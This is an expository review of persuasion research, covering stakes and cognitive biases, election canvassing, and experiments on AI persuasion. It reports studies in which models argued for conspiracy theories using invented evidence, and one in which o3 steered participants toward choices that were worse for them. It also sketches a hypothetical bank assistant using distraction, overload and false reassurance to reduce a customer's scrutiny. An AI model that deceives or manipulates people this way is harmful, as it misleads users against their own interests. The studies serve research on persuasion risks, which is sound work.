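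## Do high stakes protect people's judgement outside persuasion experiments?

Even the involved students in the persuasion experiments had little at stake, so people deciding about a mortgage or an operation might reason better than those students did. Economists have long raised the same objection to laboratory studies of poor reasoning. In 1986, Richard Thaler summarized it as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and added that this was an empirical question.

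In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether high stakes protect people's judgement in a study of 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They chose Kenya because they could afford to offer many people there more than a month's income.

### A month's income for a right answer

The students worked on four kinds of problem, each of which tends to produce a particular mistake:

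- **Base-rate neglect.** One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Most people answer far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.
- **Failure of contingent thinking.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and each has a number on one side and a colour on the other. Which cards could show that a friend is lying when he says that all his even-numbered cards are green on the back? The answer is the 8 and the brown card, but people often turn over the green one, which can't prove him wrong.
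- **Intuitive wrong answers.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- **Anchoring.** Students typed in a number close to 20 or 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then gave their own estimate. The first number should have no effect on the estimate, but it usually does.

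The correct answer to the cancer question is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. Enke and colleagues also gave students easier versions of two of the problems. One replaced the percentages with counts of women and a diagram. The other replaced the cards' numbers and colours with a bar's rule that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 18.

Each student first answered two questions of one kind for a flat payment, and then two of another kind with a bonus on offer. Students were randomly assigned a maximum bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30), a normal laboratory payment, or 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Because the questions without a bonus always came first, practice or tiredness could distort any comparison with them, but this problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two bonuses.

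Students spent no longer on the questions with the normal bonus than with no bonus. The very high bonus made them spend about 40% longer, but their answers hardly improved.

| Problem | Correct with the normal bonus | Change with the very high bonus (points) | Largest gain within the 95% interval (points) | Extra time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive wrong answers | 38% | +9.9 | 18 | 35% |
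| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 | 47% |
| Base rates, as counts | 25% | +7.5 | 18 | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 | 3 | 30% |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 | 14 | 28% |

Only the improvement on the intuitive problems was statistically significant. In the anchoring problem, replacing the low number with the high one raised students' estimates by about 30 points on a 100-point scale, whichever bonus they were offered. They spent 24% longer on the problem when the bonus was very high.

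Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people to forecast the results. Of these, 45 were researchers and the rest were Harvard students who had studied experimental economics. The forecasters knew how well participants did without a bonus. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the normal bonus and by another 25% with the very high one. They were right that errors would remain, but they overestimated the improvement on every problem.

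### Why more effort didn't remove the errors

Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is mostly conceptual, and that people need the right way of looking at a problem more than they need effort.

The bat-and-ball problem is easier because anyone who doubts the first answer can check it by adding up the prices. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110, and together they cost 120. The cancer question can't be checked this way. To see why 80% is wrong, a student has to realise that healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, so most positive results come from healthy women. A student who hasn't realised this can spend ten more minutes on the question without finding the mistake.

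The students also had little sense of being wrong. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence in their answers at 6.2 for the cards and the intuitive problems, 5.3 for base rates and 4.6 for anchoring. The bonus hardly changed these ratings. Perhaps students knew their extra effort hadn't helped much, or perhaps they were so sure of their first answer that they saw little reason to keep working on it. The second explanation fits the sufficiency principle, because someone who already feels nearly certain has little confidence left to gain. It would also help explain why students spent only 72 more seconds per question, on average, for a chance at a month's income.

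Enke and colleagues chose problems that mislead most people, so their results don't mean that stakes never improve judgement. But in a 1999 review of research using smaller payments, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth similarly reported that no replicated study had made such errors disappear just by raising incentives.

### From puzzles to persuasion

Nobody gave the students in the Nairobi study an argument to evaluate or a source to trust, so the study doesn't test the claim that people with more at stake become better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Seeing that somebody else's reason is bad may be easier than finding the right answer alone, as the students had to, and this may also be true when the wrong answer comes from an AI system.

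This evidence is relevant to flaws that careful readers overlook. A clinic might sell an expensive treatment by telling women with a positive result that the test catches 80% of cancers. The figure is true, but if a frightened patient reasons as most of the students did, she will overestimate her risk however much she cares and however closely she studies it. The Dutch students who read about the oral exam had similar trouble with weak evidence for a probability.

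Of the four, anchoring is the most like a persuasion cue such as the athlete endorsers, who had no detectable effect on students choosing a razor. The Nairobi students had worked out the anchor from their own phone numbers, so they could see that it was arbitrary, but it influenced them just as much when the bonus was a month's income. This may be because the razor advertisement gave readers arguments they could judge instead of relying on the endorsers, whereas most of the Nairobi students probably knew little about light travelling to Jupiter. When people have little other information, high stakes may not stop them from using an irrelevant number.

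### Campaigns that fail to move voters

Elections have persuaders, and their consequences are far larger than any laboratory bonus. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. In most of these studies, a real campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by letter, phone, canvasser or advertisement, and researchers compared these voters' choices with those of voters the campaign had not contacted.

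The table gives the average effects in the earlier studies, in percentage points of support for the campaign's side. In a primary, a party's supporters choose its candidate, so all the candidates belong to the same party. A ballot measure is a proposal that people vote on directly.

| Type of vote and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
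| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign wins about one vote for every 800 people it contacts. Among the larger effects, only the one for ballot measures has an interval that excludes zero, so the others could be zero. Kalla and Broockman find a clearer early effect, of 3.16 points, when they leave out one study, but this is weak support because they excluded the study for its unusual results.

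Their own studies provide better evidence about timing. They worked with Working America, whose door-to-door canvassers asked voters which issue was most urgent for them and their families, then talked about the candidates' records on that issue. In four experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was about −0.25 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 2.

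The canvassers had shown that they could persuade voters. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, their canvassing raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In late August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by 5.9 points. When Kalla and Broockman surveyed the same Ohio voters again near election day, the effect had disappeared. The same canvassing close to the election had no measurable effect even at first.

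Ohio voters had the same Senate seat at stake in August and November, so the stakes can't explain why the canvassing stopped working. Greater involvement could explain it, if voters became more interested as the election approached and examined the canvassers' claims more carefully. But several other explanations fit the results at least as well.

### Did careful thought protect the voters?

Voters may resist leaflets and online advertisements because they never notice them, but this is unlikely to explain why they resisted canvassers who spoke to them face to face. It is also unlikely that they had received so many visits that one more made no difference, because Kalla and Broockman found that the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit.

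The two sides' efforts also didn't simply cancel out. To undo the effect on the chosen voters without also influencing the comparison group, an opponent would have had to know who was in which group. Competition could still weaken each message, because people who have heard both sides are less likely to hear anything new. But most of the primaries were competitive too, so competition alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

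Party labels are a more likely cause. If the word "Democrat" or "Republican" beside a name makes a voter as sure of her choice as she wants to be, she has no reason to examine what a canvasser tells her. She will be hard to persuade because she relies on the label, not because she has weighed the arguments. A ballot measure has no party label beside it, so the message has more chance of influencing her.

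The label may also give her a side to defend. She might then resist strong arguments as well as weak ones, as people in the meta-analysis of involvement did when an issue involved their values.

Kalla and Broockman, citing Petty and Cacioppo, offer another explanation: by election day, voters have usually seen the relevant information and retained what matters to them. One more fact then does little to change their views, even if they have an open mind. It would have more effect a few months before the election, or in a primary between little-known candidates.

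Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tried to separate the effects of party loyalty and prior knowledge in four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. Voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, so messages about Biden should have had larger effects if knowledge limits persuasion, and they did. Kalla told Grossmann (2022), in *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, that messages about Biden moved the gap between the candidates by about four points and messages about Trump by about one and a half. Favourable messages about Biden also won over some Republicans, including strong ones, which is hard to explain if party loyalty makes people reject unwelcome information.

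Specific messages were more persuasive than vague ones, so people seem to have paid some attention to the content. But one of the most effective messages credited Biden with acting quickly against Ebola as vice president. Voters couldn't check that claim from the message itself, just as students couldn't check the razor's test results.

These results suggest that prior knowledge is a good part of the explanation, though they come from a single election between two unusual candidates. Kalla also warned against expecting effects of the same size outside surveys, in which people say how they would vote moments after reading a message. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, similarly argue that research on isolated parts of a campaign probably overstates their effects, partly because it is often done when voters' party identities are not fully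 active.

If careful thought protects voters, good arguments should still persuade them. The average effects in the field experiments combine messages of every quality, so they can't show whether voters told good arguments from bad ones. An average near zero could mean that careful voters accepted some messages and turned against others, or that voters ignored nearly all of them. Results across the general election studies varied no more than chance would produce, which fits voters ignoring the messages slightly better.

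Some voters who cared about an issue were easier to persuade. During the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an organisation that supported abortion rights. It surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then wrote to tell them that the sitting senator did not consistently share their view, which many hadn't realised. The letters corrected their beliefs and increased support for his opponent by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.6). Kalla and Broockman caution that this effect may be a fluke, because it is one of very few positive results among many studies. But involvement research would lead us to expect it from a message that appeals to people's values. Those voters changed their minds because they cared about abortion, and the same method might have worked with a false claim about the senator.

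Nearly all of these field experiments also measured the effect of a single contact, such as one letter or visit, so they don't rule out a larger effect from a whole campaign or from the long conversations an AI system could have with each voter.

### One vote and the whole election

Even when an election matters a lot, each voter has little practical reason to study it, because a single vote almost never decides the result. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that this makes it reasonable for many people to stay ignorant about politics.

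Suppose one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people. If a voter thinks only of herself, choosing well is worth

$1,000 / 10,000,000 = $0.0001,

which wouldn't pay her to read a leaflet. If she counts the benefit to everybody, it is worth

100,000,000 × $1,000 / 10,000,000 = $10,000,

which would justify weeks of study. The stakes look tiny or large depending on whose interests she counts, and her involvement needn't match either figure. The students in Nairobi had a much simpler incentive, since a correct answer could earn them the whole bonus, and even that didn't correct most of their mistakes.

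Many people do care intensely about elections, although their own vote is very unlikely to change the result. They may follow politics because it expresses their values or their loyalty to a group, or because their friends talk about it. This kind of involvement can make them read a great deal, but it gives them less reason to be even-handed than a choice that would hurt them if they got it wrong. A man who chooses the wrong boiler will have a cold house, but if he votes for the wrong senator, the result will nearly always be the same as if he had voted for the right one, so his mistaken opinion does him almost no harm.

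A campaign's incentives are different because it gains from every vote it moves. The field experiments can't distinguish an effect of one vote in 800 from zero, but a campaign that reached eight million people would gain 10,000 votes from it, enough to win a close race. None of those voters would have had much to gain personally by checking what the campaign told them.

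## Do AI systems persuade people on matters they care about?

Unlike the campaigns in those field experiments, an AI system can talk with each voter at length and reply to her objections. Most experiments on AI persuasion have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and measured people's opinions before and after a conversation. Few also measured how much participants cared about the issue.

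### Conspiracy theories that matter to their believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory, gave their evidence for it, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then received these answers with an instruction to argue against the theory. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

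Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation. The effect was still 12.7 points when they assumed that everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original belief.

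People also rated how important the theory was to their personal beliefs or their understanding of the world. The conversation had less effect on those who rated the theory more important (p = .025). Among those who gave the highest rating, the conversation lowered belief by 5.84 points, less than half the average. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 11.35, so the true effect in this group could be almost nothing or nearly as large as the average in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues also estimated the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The median estimate for people who called their theory extremely important was 9.7 points. Importance therefore seems to have weakened the effect but not removed it.

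A conspiracy theory that supports someone's understanding of the world involves their values more than it affects any practical outcome. In Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis, people with this kind of involvement resisted even strong arguments, and the conspiracy believers seem to have done the same. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true, so the people who cared most were somewhat more resistant to accurate evidence that they were wrong. Since nearly everyone heard a good case, the experiments can't show whether these people would have been better or worse than others at rejecting a bad one.

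Slight evidence suggests that the quality of the model's case mattered. About 1.2% of people, or roughly 26, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the MK Ultra programme. The conversation did not significantly reduce their belief, and its effect differed significantly from its effect on belief in the other theories (p = .001). These people may have recognised a weak argument, or the model may have admitted that they were right.

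People were not randomly assigned to find a theory important, so those who did may also have known more about it or had more friends who believed it. In a combined analysis of demographic and personal characteristics, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently changed the effect. People with more of either kind changed their minds more. So even in a conversation full of facts, it seems to matter whether people trust the source. Trust could work as a simple cue, but it could also make people more willing to accept facts they have no time to check.

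Costello and colleagues interpret the lasting change as a sign of the central route, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that careful thought produces durable attitudes. This is plausible, but durability alone is weak evidence because attitudes can last for other reasons. They acknowledge that each conversation mixed rational argument with social cues, and they did not randomly vary the two.

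The psychologist Robbie Sutton praised the work but disputed another of its conclusions, that the results challenge theories in which conspiracy beliefs serve psychological needs. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he thinks those needs remain after the conversation, and most people still believed their theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, and a belief that falls by 17 points can still influence what someone does.

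### When an AI system argues for a falsehood

Most worries about AI persuaders are that they will lead people to false conclusions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers randomly chose whether the model would argue for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the condition that required truthful arguments.

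The table shows how far average belief moved in the direction the model was told to argue, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only truthful arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
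| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

A fifth company model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. People assigned to hear it argue for a theory ended up believing that theory 14 points less.

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as when arguing against them, unless its instructions required it to be truthful. With the safeguards off, people rated its arguments for conspiracies as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). The arguments for conspiracies were strong by the usual definition in persuasion research, even though 26.5% of their claims were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims in the arguments against.

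Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its success in promoting conspiracies by about two-thirds, partly because the model then sometimes argued against the conspiracy. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, so a listener who carefully checked each fact might find nothing wrong.

Two results were more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the harm, although it took place immediately after the first and people knew they had probably been misled.

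We can learn little from these experiments about how people respond when an issue matters to them. To take part, people had to rate their confidence in the theory between 25 and 75, which excluded committed believers and firm sceptics. People who are unsure may still care, as when a parent doesn't know whether a vaccine is dangerous and cares very much about the answer. But Costello and colleagues did not report whether people who cared more were harder to mislead.

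The researchers did test whether other characteristics predicted how much people's beliefs would change. They measured the gap in belief change between people who heard one side and people who heard the other. This gap was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI and 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in AI use. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

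In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. The case in favour raised it by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase quite reached statistical significance. Gemini produced no detectable increase, though it had persuaded people privately.

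Costello and colleagues suggest that people become more careful when sharing something false could damage their reputation. This resembles impression-relevant involvement. If they are right, concern about reputation protects the readers of a post more than its writer, who may still privately believe the falsehood. But the posts were only an exercise, so nobody's reputation was at risk.

### Strong opinions and elections

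Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with access to personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human debater without it. Salvi and colleagues also sorted the topics they assigned by whether people's opinions on them tend to be of low, medium or high strength.

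This comes closer to testing involvement than most AI experiments do, but a topic that divides the country may not matter much to a particular debater. The experiment also had twelve conditions, combining three levels of opinion strength, two kinds of opponent, and the presence or absence of personal information. Each condition had only a few dozen debates, too few to show reliably whether strong opinions reduce the AI's advantage.

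Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans written arguments, tailored to each reader, on ten topics where opinions had changed easily in that study. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective (*d* = 0.30), especially for readers who initially disagreed. GPT-4's tailored texts moved opinions no more than a neutral text did, so tailoring alone does not make an AI system persuasive. Opinions moved least on questions such as whether social networks make people stupid. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that people had already settled these questions from daily experience. That may be true, but they did not measure how settled or important the opinions were.

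Elections are a harder test because many voters care about them. Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments in which voters talked with an AI system that argued for a candidate in a national election. It moved supporters of the other candidate by up to about four points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about ten in Canada and Poland. The smaller American effect fits the evidence that people are harder to persuade about candidates they already know well, but the countries differ in too many ways to be sure that this is the reason.

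These effects look much larger than those of real campaigns, but Kalla's warning about opinions measured moments after a message applies here too. The volunteers had also agreed to read what the persuader wrote, whereas a voter at home can stop reading. The experiments show that people will change their opinions on a matter with large public consequences when an AI system has their attention, but not whether the voters who cared most changed theirs less. No voter had much to gain personally from judging the arguments well.

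### Does AI keep its advantage with people who disagree?

Early comparisons suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 effects from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no average difference (*g* = 0.02). The studies tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and their results varied widely.

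Newer models did better against much stronger human opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters who had helped choose the policies, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

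The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on the 100-point scale (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Among people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded changed the AI's advantage over humans. Only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue reliably did. The advantage was 8.7 points among people with low initial agreement (25th percentile) and 3.7 among those with high initial agreement (75th percentile). It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

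Neither characteristic measures involvement. Someone can disagree completely with a proposal about parking charges and never think about it again. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, people who already agree also have less room to move up the scale. The comparison also concerns the AI's lead over human persuaders. If caring about an issue made people equally resistant to both, that lead would stay the same even though caring had protected them.

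The AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the others. This fits the idea that people need to know something about a subject to resist a persuader who knows more, but ordinary differences in knowledge offered only slight protection against the AI's extra persuasiveness.

Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. In the conspiracy study, by contrast, the change lasted two months with no detectable decline. The difference might come from the longer delay, or from people continuing to hear about public policies from other sources. The decline makes it harder to treat the lasting change in conspiracy beliefs as typical of AI persuasion.

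### When people had money to lose

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away, since people can change an opinion rating without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus, then talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with a professional fundraiser, or had a conversation about a neutral topic. They could then donate any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

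AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). AI made more people donate and raised the average gift among those who did. About four and a half months later, when people faced a new decision about donating, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

This is good evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say, but weaker evidence about important decisions. The most anyone could lose was a pound they had just been given, and many people would be glad to give that to a children's charity. A request for £1,000 of their savings would make them consider whether they could still afford the rent. The researchers did not vary the amount, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the AI's advantage would be smaller or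 larger with more money at stake.

Unlike the donation study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which people could make an objectively wrong choice. Participants chose among three policy proposals according to values the researchers assigned to them, such as liking fast technological development and disliking public trust in AI. They knew only some of the proposals' effects. A persuader, either another person or OpenAI's model o3, knew all the effects and tried to steer them to a proposal that wasn't the best one for them. Participants earned $1 each time they made the best choice.

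When persuaders had to learn the participant's values through conversation, o3 succeeded in 51% of 43 games and humans in 34% of 44. In a separate experiment, o3 succeeded in 6% of games against a simple program that had the same kind of assigned values but responded only to relevant facts.

So a dollar was not enough to make people decide as the program did. The participants had understood the task, because the researchers excluded games in which the participant's first choice didn't match the assigned values. But people and the program also differed in what they revealed. The program never volunteered information, while a friendly human might tell the persuader what she wanted and so help it select the right facts. Every participant had the same incentive, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have helped. The Nairobi study gives some reason to doubt it, since offering a month's income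 barely improved answers to most of its problems.

### Many claims, true or false

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come largely from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI systems write at human length and speed, the systems' effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving them no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

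The same restriction reduced the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of *accurate* claims explained less, 75%. These figures compare group averages, and the restriction also changed length and speed, so they don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

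People were poor at noticing false claims. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, people were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in 2025, found a more direct conflict between persuasion and truth. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model pushed to produce many striking facts may run out of true ones. The conflict isn't inevitable, though, because the claims that changed the conspiracy believers' minds were nearly all true. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others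 were much less accurate.

Involvement can't easily solve this problem. If a reader gets 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, she has about 23 seconds for each, including the time she spends writing her own messages. However much she cares, she can't check them all before she replies. She could stop and look things up, but the experiments measured participants' opinions as soon as the conversation ended.

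Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong. Their data can't separate these explanations. An experiment could help if it varied involvement along with the number and quality of the claims, as Petty and Cacioppo did in 1984.

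### Personal advice and everyday conversation

People also take their own problems to chatbots, often ones they care about deeply. In a 2025 trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, about 2,300 people talked with GPT-4o. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice.

This shows that people will act on an AI system's advice about important parts of their lives, or at least say they have. But someone who asks for help already wants an answer, and much of the advice was probably sensible and easy to follow. A person whom a chatbot advised to go to bed earlier may already have been planning to. We therefore can't infer from the trial how many people would have followed bad advice, or advice that served somebody else's interests.

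AI systems can give people reasons without being told to persuade them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on topics such as marketing, politics and mental health, some with instructions to persuade and some without. All but three of the 7,657 replies they analysed from models without such instructions contained at least one persuasive technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of these replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit.

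The definition is so broad that giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, so much of what it covers is normal in a helpful answer. The techniques also varied by topic. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall, and compliments and appeals to positive emotion were also more common. These may be just what a distressed person needs, but they can also act as cues, because a kind reply can seem wiser than it is. Poungpeth and colleagues used simulated users, so their audit does not show whether the warmth made anyone more willing to accept the advice.

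### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly varied involvement, argument quality and apparent source credibility together. Hölbling and colleagues coded the studies in their meta-analysis for model, topic, message length and several other features, but not involvement. The conspiracy study has the most direct evidence on importance, but it only compared people who already differed in how important the belief was to them. The claim that caring about an issue protects people from AI persuaders still depends mostly on the older experiments with human sources.

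A better test could start from the exam experiment. Participants would discuss a proposed rule with an AI system after being told, at random, either that the rule would affect them next year or that it would affect only people elsewhere in ten years. Half would hear that the system had an excellent record on such questions, and half that it was an untested prototype. The system would use either strong or weak arguments, as judged in a pretest.

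A language model normally chooses its own arguments and adapts them to the listener. If involved people asked harder questions, they might get better answers, and the researchers could mistake better arguments for a change in how people judged them. The system should therefore draw the same number of arguments from a fixed set in every conversation. The researchers should also ask some people for their opinion only after the conversation, because Carpenter's meta-analysis found weaker effects when studies measured attitudes both before and after a message, as nearly all the AI experiments did.

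The experiment would have to be large. Suppose *N* people divide evenly among the conditions, and let *δ* be the number of standard deviations by which involvement widens the gap between strong and weak arguments. The standard error of that estimate is about 4/√*N*. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual .05 level, *δ* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

*N* ≈ (2.8 × 4 / *δ*)² = (11.2 / *δ*)².

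The experiment would need about 100 people if *δ* were 1.14, as in the Ohio State studies, and about 7,400 if it were 0.13, as in the studies by other researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly that many, so an experiment that large is feasible. An experiment could also test whether a trusted source influences involved people more when the arguments agree with its reputation than when they contradict it, but it would need four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

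Some of the strong arguments should also be accurate, while others should contain invented evidence that sounds just as good. The researchers should correct the false evidence for all participants at the end. Involved participants might reject the weak arguments but still accept the invented evidence, as the students did with the razor's made-up test results. To test whether they would spot false evidence if they had the means to check it, the researchers could give half of them time and a search engine before asking for their opinions.

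## Can an AI system lower the effort people put into a judgement?

How much someone cares about a decision and how sure they feel about it can both change during a conversation. An AI system that changed either one might lead them to think less about an important decision, and they would then be more likely to accept bad arguments.

### Ways of getting people to think less

Suppose a bank builds an assistant to sell its own pension fund, and a customer asks it whether to move her savings there. She could lose a lot if the fund is bad, so according to both models she will study the arguments for it if she can.

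The assistant could make the transfer seem less relevant to her, for instance by calling it paperwork that changes nothing until she retires. It could make her feel less responsible for the choice by telling her that a team of advisers will also look at it. It could distract her with questions about something else, or overload her with a long, dense answer. It could raise her confidence early by giving her good advice on other matters before she asks about the pension. Or it could lower how sure she wants to be before deciding by telling her that she can switch back at any time. Under the sufficiency principle, either of these last two changes would lead her to stop thinking sooner.

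Most of the evidence that such methods work comes from experiments in which people, not AI systems, used them. The best-established method is to make an issue seem remote. In the exam experiment, moving the exam ten years away made students rely more on the source and less on the arguments. Petty and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, by Johnson and Scileppi (1969) and Rhine and Severance (1970), in which a source's credibility had more influence on less involved people.

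But the students in the exam experiment learned about the exam and its date from the experimenters, and had no reason to doubt either. The bank's customer already knows that the savings are hers and that she will need them. The experiments show how people treat a message once they believe the issue is remote, but not that a persuader can easily convince people that something they already care about is remote.

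### Distraction and shared responsibility

Petty places heavy distraction, like low relevance, at the low-thinking end of the continuum. The classic evidence comes from two experiments he published with Gary Wells and Timothy Brock in 1976. Students listened to a recorded message while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The X flashed more often for some students than for others, and the message contained either strong arguments or weak ones that were easy to refute. As distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak arguments and less with the strong ones.

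This helped to settle an older dispute about why distraction could make a message more persuasive. The results suggest that distraction interrupts whatever thoughts people would otherwise have had, which are mostly objections when the message is weak and mostly favourable when it is strong. Another explanation was that people value a message more when they have had to work to hear it, but in that case distraction should have helped strong and weak arguments alike.

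Distraction should therefore help the bank only if its case for the fund is weak. Extra time can also undo the effect. In later research, argument strength affected distracted people as much as others once they had longer to think. A customer who saves the assistant's answer and rereads it that evening may think of most of the objections she missed.

A long answer that overloads a reader also gives her more reasons to agree, whereas the flashing X had nothing to do with the message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded more when they made more claims, but this doesn't show that people were too overloaded to think of objections.

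In 1980, Petty, Stephen Harkins and Kipling Williams asked students to evaluate a message, telling some that they were the only judge and others that they were one of ten. Students who thought they were judging alone responded more favourably to strong arguments and less favourably to weak ones than students who thought they shared the responsibility.

*Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) reports a similar effect on judgements that combine several pieces of information. In the second of its two experiments, which had 41 participants, people who judged alone used more of the available information than people who shared the task. A simple formula that gave each piece of information a fixed weight also predicted the judgements of those working alone better, so they may have judged more consistently. The experiment was small, but it extends the finding to a task that involved no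 persuasion.

In these experiments, people shared the task with other people. A user might feel that an AI system shares responsibility in the same way, especially if it has already compared the options and recommended one. However, the students only had to give an opinion, whereas the customer would bear the whole loss if the fund did badly. If she keeps that in mind, she may work just as hard as she would alone.

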